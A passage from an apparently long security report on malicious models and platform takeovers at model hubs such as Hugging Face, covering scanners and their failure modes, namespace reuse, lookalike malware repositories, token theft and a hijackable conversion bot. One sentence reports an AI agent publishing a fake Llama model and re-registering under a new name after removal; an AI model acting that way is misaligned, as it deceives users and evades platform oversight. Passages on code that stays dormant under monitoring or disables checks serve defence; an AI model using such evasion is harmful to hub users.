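They also surveyed 62 people, without telling them that the survey was about security. The results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Participants looked at four short scripts, rated how comfortable they would be running each one, and explained any discomfort.

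| Script | Average comfort out of 10 | Worried about harmful code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some of this extra comfort is reasonable, since both settings do block known attacks. But with safe mode on, only four of the 44 participants outside cybersecurity still worried about harmful code, compared with four of the nine cybersecurity specialists. Of all 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners.

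The survey was small, and the researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The change in ratings between the four scripts is more convincing, because the same people rated them all.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* covers 612 issues, code changes and forum posts about `trust_remote_code` and PyTorch Hub's equivalent setting. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read descriptive information about a model, when it lets the library run the model's code. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version.

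These discussions can't show how common such mistakes are, because people who post about a setting have often had trouble with it. Some of the developers who posted understood the danger well. A few copied the repository and edited the code themselves to avoid turning the setting on, which left them with their own version to maintain.

### When the platform opens the file

On a laptop, harmful code in a model can reach anything the user's account can, such as documents, saved passwords and perhaps a token for the user's own models. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that pickle also endangers the companies that host models. A format converter is an obvious target because it has access to other people's repositories. A serving engine may also load a stranger's file on a machine that handles other customers' prompts.

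In its advisory on the flaw that let a model file bypass the user's consent, GitLab lists model servers, automated build systems and model-evaluation workers among the systems at high risk. It warns that an attacker could steal credentials from them and move on to other systems. The damage also depends on the permissions of the program that loads the file. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw in an NVIDIA library for recommendation systems that could let a malicious model file run code as root, the account with full administrative rights.

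Automated workers are less protected than a developer who loads a few models a month and can consider each one. A model converter, for example, opens files from anyone who asks, and nobody is there to read a warning. If its operator turns on `trust_remote_code` to load unusual models, the setting may apply to every file the converter opens.

The dependency graph should therefore include an arrow from the uploaded file to the worker that opens it, and arrows from the worker to everything its credentials can change. Through that worker, an uploaded model could affect thousands of other models even if no user ever downloads it.

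## How platforms scan uploaded models for harmful code

A hub can check an uploaded file before any converter, server or user loads it. The same few scanners read every upload, so a blind spot in one of them affects everyone who relies on the hub's warnings. Scanners use three main methods:

| Method | What it examines | What triggers an alarm | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | The file's instructions, without running them | A function on a list of dangerous ones | Misses dangerous functions that aren't on the list and flags harmless uses of those that are |
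| Allowlist | The functions that the file names as it loads | A function that this type of model doesn't need | Blocks harmless models with unusual needs |
| Runtime monitor | The model's effects on an isolated test computer | Behaviour that is abnormal for a model or matches a known attack | Misses code that does nothing during the test |

### What Hugging Face's labels tell users

Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners when Digregorio and colleagues tested safe-loading settings in 2025. According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face scans public repositories with its own tools and with Guardian, from the security company Protect AI. It shows the results as labels beside the files.

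Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The platform had marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so a third of the files carried a warning that left the decision to the user. Qin and colleagues counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless when they used them to test other scanners. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result, and a user who saw no warning on one of these might have assumed it had passed.

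Different companies' scanners also sometimes give different results for the same model. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that its scanner sometimes flags models that Hugging Face doesn't, and vice versa.

### Static scanners

A static scanner reads the instructions in a model file and checks the functions they name against a list. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and Protect AI's ModelScan look mainly for functions known to be dangerous. Trail of Bits' Fickling warns about any function that isn't on its trusted list.

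Ordinary antivirus software is a poor substitute for scanners designed to check models. In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) submitted five known malicious models to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with multiple antivirus products. None of its 64 scanners flagged any of the five.

Specialised scanners do well against known attacks, but their lists of dangerous functions are never complete. Nambiar and colleagues put harmful code into 1,000 harmless models, using obscure Python packages that can run commands. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught only 44. Longer lists would catch more but also cause more false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions as attackers.

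One remedy is to check how a file uses each function. MalHug, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2024, extracted code from models and from the scripts that load datasets, then traced how data moved through it, for example from a private file to a network connection. It compared the result with patterns from known attacks. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran MalHug for more than three months on its own copy of Hugging Face. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, MalHug found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Some stole browser passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

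DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, simulates loading a pickle file without running the dangerous steps. It records which inputs each function would receive and checks whether that use makes sense for a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO flagged all the malicious models and 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its developers also assembled the test collection, which includes a type of attack they discovered, so other scanners were at some disadvantage.

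### PickleBall's allowlists

The PickleBall loader permits only what a particular type of model needs. Kellas and colleagues' program starts with the library's own definition of the model and lists every type of object the model can contain, then every type those objects can contain, until it finds nothing new. It produces one list of what a model file may import and another of the functions the file may call. For most of the 16 libraries they tested, the first list had between 750 and 1,100 entries and the second had 61. Building the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a developer has to repeat this only when the library changes.

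If a file names something that isn't on the lists, PickleBall puts a harmless placeholder in the model and stops only if the program tries to use the placeholder. Otherwise, it would reject many models over leftover training information that is no longer needed.

PickleBall couldn't load 51 of the 252 harmless models in its test, or about 20%. PyTorch's own restricted loader did worse, blocking 95. Two versions of YOLO, a popular image-recognition library, accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, because YOLO files don't name their components consistently. Eleven of the 16 libraries had no failures. A hub could probably use PickleBall for most libraries now, but YOLO users would run into constant errors.

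Kellas and colleagues point out that an attacker might still combine functions the lists permit to do harm, although they know of no such attack.

### Watching what a model does

Updates to static scanners can also lag behind new attacks. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Keras that researchers disclosed in early 2025. Hugging Face added a rule from Protect AI to detect it, but other scanners on the hub still missed the attack weeks later.

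A runtime monitor can detect harmful code without identifying how the attacker hid it. The monitor loads the model on an isolated computer and records the system calls made during loading, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Code that steals a password file has to open that file at some point, however well the attacker disguised the code.

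The monitor then has to distinguish theft from the normal work of loading a model. DynaHug, built by Nambiar and colleagues, learns how often harmless models for a given task make each type of system call, and flags any model whose pattern of calls is unusual. In the main test, on models that generate text, it caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious models and wrongly flagged one of 2,025 harmless ones. The researchers made 2,000 of the malicious models by adding harmful code to harmless ones.

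DynaHug did much worse on models for other tasks. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran it on the 84 malicious and 252 harmless files used to test PickleBall, and it flagged all 336. They attribute this to DynaHug having been trained only on text-generation models, which made everything else look abnormal. Nambiar and colleagues train a separate version for each task, so this test was harsher than DynaHug's intended use. But a hub would have to know each model's task before choosing a version, and the uploader normally states the task.

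Digregorio and colleagues took a simpler approach with their monitor, MOAT. For each framework, they listed the actions a model may take while loading or making a prediction, and MOAT treats anything else as suspicious. The lists for three frameworks needed only 27 distinct entries, because models perform far fewer kinds of actions than ordinary programs. MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face as they loaded, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They left out another 12% of the files they collected because those files needed software that wasn't installed.

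MOAT's miss rate depends on what counts as malicious. It missed 21 of the 80 models in PickleBall's collection that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. Most of the 21 only printed a message or did something similarly harmless, so Digregorio and colleagues relabelled all of them as benign, which reduced the misses to zero. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to detect damage, but a hub might still want to know about a file that prints a message as it loads, since its author could replace the message with something worse.

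### How ModelShield works

Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of system calls, most of them from the framework or the computer's own software. ModelShield, which Ali and Case published in November 2026, tries to work out which calls the model itself caused. It has six steps:

1. **Identify the format.** ModelShield reads the configuration file and the file extensions to decide how to load the model. If an extension is ambiguous, it checks the first bytes of the file. It supports 36 formats from 17 frameworks.
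2. **Generate an input.** Some harmful code runs only when someone uses the model. ModelShield therefore creates a suitable test input, such as a random image or a short sequence of tokens, and requests a prediction.
3. **Tag the framework's calls.** Whenever the framework starts to load the model or make a prediction, ModelShield attaches an identification number to that piece of work and records which of the two it is.
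4. **Trace system calls in the kernel.** The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every system call passes through it. A small program there records each call, along with details such as the file path or network address. The model can't see this program, so harmful code has more trouble noticing that someone is watching.
5. **Attribute the calls to the model.** If the model starts another program, the new program inherits the identification number. ModelShield can then trace its system calls back to the model, even through several programs in a row.
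6. **Match patterns of attack.** ModelShield compares the calls with 195 patterns, which cover data theft, remote control, ransomware and five other kinds of attack. One pattern for theft consists of opening a private key, reading it, connecting to an outside computer and sending data. The amount sent has to be close to the amount read, which helps to rule out a model that reads a system file and separately downloads its weights.

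Ali and Case looked for gaps in the patterns by having GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, read the system calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one malicious model, and they added a pattern for it. It also confidently flagged a harmless model, so a person has to review its suggestions.

### Forty-one malicious models

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. The sample included 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data-science site that also hosts models. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

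Few of these 41 seem to have been serious attempts to harm anyone. The names of 31 contain "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), which suggests they were made to test scanners. Thirty-five had no recorded downloads. Ali and Case describe two as real-world malware. Hugging Face's malware scanner had fully flagged six and partly flagged one more.

One of the two real attacks was a model presented as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. It opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's computer. The hub's scanners missed it for three days, during which it was downloaded 108 times. Hugging Face removed it within two days of Ali and Case's report. The repository described a model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was only about 10 kilobytes, so checking the file size might have raised suspicion much earlier.

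Ali and Case also ran four static scanners on the 41 models. The table combines those results with the false alarms from PickleBall's collection and the time each tool took per model. ModelAudit is another open-source scanner.

| Tool | Caught, out of 41 | Share caught | False alarms on 252 harmless files | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% | 16 | 2.33 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% | 16 | 0.07 |
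| Fickling | 33 | 80% | 252 | 0.06 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% | 91 | 2.45 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 100% | 0 | 12.34 |

The 41 malicious models are the ones ModelShield found, so its 100% does not measure how many malicious models it can catch. A malicious model that only ModelAudit detected would not appear in the table. The other shares have the same problem because they are also percentages of those 41.

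Ali and Case therefore ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected everything any of them flagged. They found eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had caught. Two of the three it missed crashed before their harmful code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it. On PickleBall's collection, ModelShield caught 47 of the 84 malicious files. Most of the files it missed ran without doing anything harmful, but nine needed Windows or packages that weren't installed. ModelShield caught five of those nine once the researchers installed the missing packages.

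DynaHug could have covered only five of the 41 (12%). It can't load the 32 that aren't in PyTorch's format, and four of the remaining nine attacked only when someone used the model.

Two studies of Fickling reached very different results. On PickleBall's collection, Ali and Case found that it caught two of the 84 malicious files and wrongly flagged every harmless one. Digregorio and colleagues, using almost the same files, found that it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 96 of 254 harmless ones. The two teams used different versions, and Fickling can work either as a scanner or as a restricted loader, so they may not have tested the same thing. Ali and Case also report that Fickling often failed to read the files. *Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark of ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling, counts failed and incomplete scans separately from completed scans that find nothing. Hubs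 should label them separately too, because users could otherwise mistake a failed scan for a clean result.

ModelShield is slower than static scanners but probably fast enough for a hub. One copy can process about 4,856 models a day. Hugging Face gained roughly 6,600 repositories a day in the first ten months of 2026, so two copies could keep up even if every repository contained a model. One copy would need almost two years to process the 3.2 million models already there.

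A hub that uses ModelShield has to run strangers' code, which is also what makes format converters risky. The machine that runs this code should store no credentials for other systems. Ali and Case used isolated virtual machines with no sensitive data.

### Why Protect AI counted 51,700 models

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The company had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025, so it flagged about one in 27. ModelShield found that about one in 2,600 models on the same hub was malicious.

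Most of the gap probably comes from what each of them counted. Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Its total therefore includes legitimate models that need custom code to load. An earlier Protect AI count explicitly covered models with this ability. Of more than 400,000 models, 3,354 used functions that can run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's scanners had not marked 1,347 of those as unsafe.

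The broad definition suits a company that runs a format converter with access to other people's repositories, because it could refuse all 51,700 models and lose little. But a hub that deleted them would lose much legitimate work to remove a small number of attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub receives 105,000 models, and 41 of them are malicious, as in ModelShield's scan of Hugging Face. If the hub's scanner catches 93% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 38 malicious models and 1,050 harmless ones.

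- True alarms: 0.93 × 41 ≈ 38
- False alarms: 0.01 × 104,959 ≈ 1,050
- Share of alarms that are real: 38 ÷ (38 + 1,050) ≈ 3.5%

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would work for about 180 hours and find 38 malicious models. Catching all 41 malicious models would raise the share of real alarms only to 3.8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 27%. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag no more than about one harmless model in 2,750.

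Static scanners produce many false positives. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, four scanners together flagged 565, of which eight (1.4%) were malicious.

Published false-positive rates can be misleading because they depend heavily on which harmless models the researchers chose. PickleScan flagged none of 2,025 harmless models in Nambiar and colleagues' test, 16 of 252 in Ali and Case's, and 177 of 706 in Qin and colleagues'. Nambiar and colleagues left out models that Hugging Face flagged, and Hugging Face uses PickleScan, so their rate was almost certain to be low. Qin and colleagues' sample included the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, which raised their rate slightly.

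Small tests also cannot establish the very low false-alarm rate that a hub needs. ModelShield's zero false alarms on 252 files are consistent with a true rate as high as 1.2%, which would mean more than 1,200 false alarms in the example above. MOAT provides much stronger evidence, with no false alarms in almost 78,000 files. Its true rate on similar files is probably below 0.004%, or about four false alarms in the example.

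A hub can reduce the work by running a fast static scanner first and sending only the flagged models to a runtime monitor. In the example, ModelShield would then test 1,088 models instead of 105,000. At its average of 18 seconds per model, that would take about five and a half hours instead of three weeks. However, the three malicious models that the static scanner missed would never reach the monitor. Ali and Case recommend using both methods because each catches attacks that the other misses, but a hub that acts on every alarm from either one also has to accept the static scanner's false alarms.

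### What a file scan can't catch

Harmful code can stay dormant during a test. It might wait for a certain date or a particular input, or run only on Windows. A runtime monitor then misses it, and a static scanner helps only if it recognises the code. Code can also check whether it is running in a test environment and stay inactive if it is. MOAT has no defence against this, although its developers knew of no malicious model that did this.

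A model can also do harm without running harmful code. If someone has trained it to give wrong answers about one company, a code scanner will find only ordinary numbers in its weights, and the model will make only ordinary system calls when it runs. Finding such a backdoor requires testing the model's answers or its weights.

A scan covers only the file the scanner read. A harmless-looking model may download more code when it loads, and an attacker can replace that code after the scan. An intruder in the hub's storage could also swap the model file itself without creating a new upload to scan. Users can detect a swapped file by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hash the hub published for the file it scanned. This works only if the intruder can't also change the published hash, and it wouldn't reveal changes to a model after a serving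 engine has loaded it into memory.

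## Attacks through names, accounts and build services

Most programs request a model by name, and the hub sends whatever files are stored under that name at the time. If someone else gains control of a tax-law model's repository and replaces its files, the same code that downloaded the developer's files will download the replacements. A clean scan from before the change covers only the old files.

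### Abandoned names

When a person or organisation deletes a Hugging Face account, the account's name becomes available again. Someone else can then register it and create a model with the same name as a deleted one. Any program that still requests the old model by name will get the new one. Unit 42 calls this model namespace reuse and found that it can happen in two ways.

If an owner deletes an account without transferring its models, requests for them fail with a "not found" error, so users have some warning before an attacker registers the name again. Other owners first transfer their models to a new account, perhaps after a merger. The hub then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' programs keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account, the redirect lasts only until someone registers the old name and uploads a model there. Users see no interruption,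 which may make them less suspicious, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*.

According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, anyone moving a model from one organisation to another needs administrator rights in the first and at least write access in the second. An attacker who registers an abandoned name needs neither, because they create a new repository instead of transferring the old one.

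Unit 42 also looked for abandoned names in the model catalogues of large cloud companies. Google's Vertex AI lets customers run Hugging Face models on Google's machines, and marks the ones it has verified. Several verified models were listed under Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, but could reach little else in Google's cloud from there.

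The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the service running the model. An attacker could use those permissions to gain initial access to a customer's Azure account. Customers of either company could have chosen the model from a catalogue they trusted without visiting Hugging Face. Unit 42 also found reusable names on Kaggle and in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, some of them popular.

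Unit 42 carried out both cloud takeovers as tests and removed the harmful code afterwards. Since it reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocked those models from being deployed. If the scan checks only whether the author exists, it would miss an account that is deleted and then registered by someone else between two scans. Programs that request a fixed version are safer, because an attacker can't reproduce that version's identifier with different files.

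A stranger may also register an organisation's name before the organisation does. In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, Kastner (2025) asked other members of Debian, a large Linux project, who controlled the "debian" account on Hugging Face. He couldn't join it with his Debian email address, and concluded that nobody had linked the account to the project's web domain. Hugging Face can use email domains to settle claims to a name, but a program that downloads a model by name doesn't check those domains.

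### Lookalike names

An attacker who can't obtain a famous name can register a similar one. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and redacts personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Its name on Hugging Face was openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a copy called Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy's description was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but told users to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training results while it fetched a command from a public website. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private files. Because the command was on another website, the attacker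 could change the malware without changing anything on Hugging Face.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads (almost four a second) and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated", after writing "likely" in the first version of its advisory.

HiddenLayer's published evidence mostly concerns the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten, or 1.5%, fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, but someone who can create hundreds of fake accounts can easily automate downloads too. A real user who downloaded the files was at risk only if they ran the script on Windows. The number of victims is therefore unknown,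 and 244,000 is not a useful estimate of it.

The fake likes helped HiddenLayer find more malware. Some of the accounts that left them also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with names that mentioned popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. All six contained nearly the same script, which fetched its command from the same web address. Looking for shared followers and addresses can therefore uncover lookalikes that name matching would miss.

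Removing a lookalike repository may stop the attacker only briefly. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered. The attacker used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories that imitated small test versions of Qwen2, hoping that people with powerful servers would run them. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

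The most popular of these fakes contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. It had 28,412 recorded downloads, but Pluto Security warned that this was not a count of infected servers. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which suggests that few machines mined for long.

The AI agent that published a fake Llama model in November 2026 was even faster. ThreatRoundup reports that the same account returned under a new name five hours later, with a model that had no weights and that Hugging Face did not warn about.

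Some attackers exploit the reputation of the hosting platform rather than imitate a model. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 Hugging Face applications that advertised fake video game cheats, with at least one installer carrying password-stealing malware.

### Stolen tokens

An attacker who steals a developer's access token can replace a model under its real name, without having to create a lookalike, and existing users will download the new version. Such tokens are often easy to find. According to SC Media, Lasso Security found more than 1,600 Hugging Face tokens exposed on the platform and on GitHub in December 2023, which put organisations including Microsoft and Google at risk.

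A platform can also lose many customers' credentials at once. Developers on Hugging Face store "secrets", the credentials their applications use to access other services, in the platform's settings. In Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), the company announced that it had detected unauthorised access to its application platform and suspected that the intruder had obtained some of these secrets. It did not disclose how many users this affected or how the intruder got in.

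Hugging Face revoked the Hugging Face tokens it found among the secrets and emailed their owners. It could not revoke keys to other services, such as OpenAI or a private database, so it advised users to replace any key or token themselves. An application's owner therefore had to find and replace every such key in the settings, and the thief could keep using any the owner missed.

The company also abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which made it easier to trace who had done what. It made fine-grained tokens the default. A developer can limit such a token to the access a particular program needs, so someone who steals it may reach one repository instead of every repository in the account. After intruders stole credentials used by Hugging Face's services in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) again advised users to replace their tokens and check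 their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

### The conversion bot

Hugging Face's format-conversion service had a token with unusually wide access. A user could enter the name of any public model saved with PyTorch, even one they didn't own, and the service converted it to the safer safetensors format. A bot account called SFconvertbot then sent the model's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept or reject.

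In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could take over the conversion service with a malicious model. The converter loaded the original file with pickle, so code in the file ran inside the converter's container. That container also held the token for an official Hugging Face bot and could send data to outside servers. An attacker could therefore have stolen the token and sent changes to any public repository in the bot's name.

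The service compared the sizes of the original and converted files, and rejected a conversion if they differed by more than 1%. But the malicious model ran inside the same program before this check, and HiddenLayer's researchers used it to turn the check off.

The researchers confirmed on the live service that their code ran and could contact an outside server, but they did not take the token or send malicious changes to anyone. They also built a similar application and found that changes made by one user's input remained after a page refresh. On the real service, an attacker could have used this to tamper with every model converted afterwards and to steal the tokens of people converting private models.

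The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and both Microsoft and Google had accepted some of them. Among each company's ten most downloaded models, those with an accepted change from the bot were downloaded 16.3 million times in a month. HiddenLayer reported no tampered model, so these numbers measure how many people an attack could have reached. The owners of one popular Google repository had accepted only one outside change, and it came from the bot.

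The bot couldn't change a model without the owner's approval, but this safeguard was weak in practice. People can't read a file of weights, and a message from an official bot offering a security improvement is easy to accept. An owner could have checked the proposal by converting the original file on an isolated machine and comparing the weights, which should be identical.

HiddenLayer acknowledged that running the converter in a container protected Hugging Face's own servers. But the container also held the token that could be used to send changes to other people's repositories, so those repositories were still exposed. A safer design would open the file in a worker that has no token and use a separate program to check the result and send the proposal.

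### What Insightor found in hosted applications

HiddenLayer studied one application closely. Gu and colleagues built a program called Insightor to look for similar weaknesses in 972,546 applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They collected source code, container images and metadata between September 2024 and December 2025. Insightor applies fixed rules to find simple problems, such as outdated software versions. For others, it follows data through the code, for example from a text box to a function that runs system commands. The researchers used existing tools to search for backdoors and for passwords written into files.

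One flaw in Hugging Face let a token keep working after the account that created it was deleted. When someone opens a private application, the platform issues a signed token that is valid for up to a day. The platform checked the signature but not whether the application still had the same owner. An attacker could register a name that an organisation was likely to want, create a private application, obtain a token, and then delete the application and the account. If the organisation then registered the name and created an application with the same title, the attacker's token would open it.

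The attacker has to guess both the account name and the application name. Gu and colleagues found that 51% of organisations with applications on Hugging Face had the same name as an organisation on GitHub, so account names are fairly predictable. Application names are harder to predict. In those organisations, only 515 of 10,548 applications (4.9%) exactly matched the name of a GitHub project. The attacker also has to keep renewing the pass until the organisation arrives. The attack seems a more realistic threat to a few chosen organisations than to the whole platform.

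Another flaw came from how Hugging Face creates web addresses. It joins the account name and the application name with a hyphen, so "anna/tax-helper" and "anna-tax/helper" would both become "anna-tax-helper". If both exist, the platform adds random characters to the newer address. But if Anna deletes her application, someone who registers "anna-tax" can claim the old address. Any website that still embeds Anna's application will then show the attacker's page.

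Insightor found 438,967 applications whose addresses someone could claim in this way after a deletion. The researchers counted 5,069 deletions in 30 days of monitoring. But an attacker gains most from an address that other websites still use. The researchers found only 152 websites that embedded applications, and nine of these pointed to a deleted application with a claimable address. The true number is probably higher because the search tool covers only part of the web, but nine is still a much better guide to the immediate danger than 438,967.

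### Logs that anyone could read

Hugging Face shows the button for an application's log only to its developer, but Gu and colleagues found that any user could get the log of any public application through the platform's programming interface. On Replicate, a reader needed a long random identifier, which made logs hard to find unless the developer had shared them. ModelScope restricted logs to administrators.

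Even careful developers risked exposing their secrets in logs. Insightor flagged 936 applications that kept their secrets in the platform's settings, as the official guidance recommends, but whose code appeared to print them to the log. Hugging Face removed its own tokens from logs but left other companies' keys visible. Insightor also counted another 9,372 applications that logged what users typed. Most of this was prompts, but 62 applications logged medical information.

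In a few cases, the log contained a credential for the application's editing tools. Fifteen public applications exposed one while their developers had remote editing turned on, so a stranger could have rewritten their code. Hugging Face's own training application, AutoTrain, used a logging setting that printed these credentials, and users had made 32,678 public copies of the application. All the copies inherited the setting, but they were at risk only while remote editing was on.

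Hugging Face fixed several of the flaws that Gu and colleagues reported and paid them $2,369. It had not yet fixed the readable logs when the researchers began contacting developers, so they left that flaw out of their emails.

### How accurate Insightor was

The researchers checked samples of two kinds of warning by hand. The last column below applies the confirmed share to all the warnings.

| Warning | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Estimated real cases |
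|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Secrets printed to a log | 936 | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 176 |
| User input that could run commands | 1,442 | 300 | 83 (27.7%) | 399 |

The 936 "potential credential leaks" therefore probably include fewer than 200 real ones. Many false alarms came from programs that printed only the first few characters of a key, or printed the key only when a request failed. Insightor still saved a great deal of work by narrowing almost a million applications to 936, few enough to check by hand.

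To look for missed cases, the researchers examined 100 of the 879 applications that seemed especially risky but that Insightor had not flagged. They found three missed command flaws and two missed leaks, and concluded that Insightor misses little. That conclusion seems too strong for the leaks. The researchers counted 30,876 applications that both used secrets and wrote logs. If Insightor missed a leak in 2% of those, it missed about 600, more than three times as many as it probably found. The true rate could be well below 2%, but a sample of 100 is too small to show that.

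The count of 139,475 applications with outdated development kits is based on version numbers, and 113,286 of the applications used a kit with more than one known flaw. Some applications may never use the faulty part of their kit, so an attacker may not be able to exploit the flaw in all of them.

### Backdoors that spread by copying

Gu and colleagues also reported 27 Hugging Face applications with backdoors or other malicious behaviour. Here, a backdoor is code that gives an attacker access, not hidden behaviour in a model's weights. Some applications let an outsider run commands, while others stole login details or imitated a government visa service.

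Another user duplicated one of the 27, including its backdoor. Both versions date from March 2024 and were still available in January 2026. By then, the researchers' reports to the platforms had led to only eight removals. Hugging Face records which application a duplicate came from, so when it finds a backdoor in one application, it can look up the copies. In the study, 23,533 applications on Hugging Face were duplicates, and another 1,327 on Replicate had inherited their code through model training.

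Attackers also misused the service that builds applications. The study found 43 applications with code for mining cryptocurrency, and at least two began mining while the platform was still building their containers. A monitor that runs only once the application starts would miss mining during the build.

An attacker who can't break out of one application's container into another's may still reach other applications through copied code, a reused name or a leaked token. None of these attacks depended on such a breakout. Gu and colleagues' cluster tests, described earlier, found no known weaknesses that would allow one, only weak separation between users of the same application.

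### Signs of a takeover

Each of these attacks leaves different traces, and most of the traces also have innocent causes.

| Attack | What a defender might notice | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned name | The owner's account disappears, or requests are redirected to a different owner | Everything looks normal again once the attacker registers the name |
| Lookalike | A new account copies a well-known description, or its likes come from accounts with similar names | Many people publish honest copies of popular models |
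| Stolen token | Someone uses it from a new place, followed by an unexpected commit | The developer may be travelling or using a new build service |
| Hijacked conversion bot | The bot proposes a change that nobody requested | The attacker can request a conversion first |
| Pass that outlives its owner | The pass is older than the current owner's account | Little, if the platform records both dates |
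| Reused web address | The same address leads to a different owner's application | The developer may have moved it to another account |
| Log theft | Someone other than the developer reads the log | The developer may have shared it |

An abandoned name is easiest to detect before an attacker takes it, while it still returns a "not found" error or a redirect. Once the name has an owner and a working model again, a simple check finds nothing wrong. A catalogue can still detect the change if it recorded the identifier of the last version it approved, because that identifier won't appear in the new repository's history.

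An unexpected commit can be malicious even when the owner hasn't changed. Düzgün (2026) found in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the attacker who hid a Windows remote-control program in model files published the files first and added the malicious chat template in a later update. A user who reviewed the template on the first day and then accepted updates automatically would have missed that change.

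If the tax developer signs each version with a private key, a thief who has only her access token can't produce her signature. Any version the thief uploads will be unsigned or signed by someone else, which is a clearer warning than a login from an unfamiliar city. This protection fails if a build service holds the key and signs whatever it produces, because an attacker who controls the service can then publish a malicious model with a valid signature.

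## Intrusions that began with an uploaded file and spread through the platform

A developer's stolen token covers that developer's repositories. The platform's own workers hold tokens too, and some of those open machines and storage that every customer shares. Researchers have reached such tokens by uploading a file, and in July 2026 real intruders did the same. A full intrusion of this kind has four steps:

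1. The platform opens an uploaded file on one of its workers, and a flaw lets the file run code there or read the worker's own files.
2. The intruder uses credentials within the worker's reach to take over the machine it runs on.
3. The machine's credentials, or secrets stored on it, open the cluster that the machine belongs to.
4. The cluster opens other customers' data, or the systems that build and publish software and models.

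Often only the first step of an intrusion requires a software flaw. After that, the intruder logs in with credentials that the platform issued for ordinary work. For example, a machine in a cluster has its own identity so that it can fetch the secrets its containers need, and an intruder who uses that identity can fetch them too.

### Wiz's tests on Hugging Face

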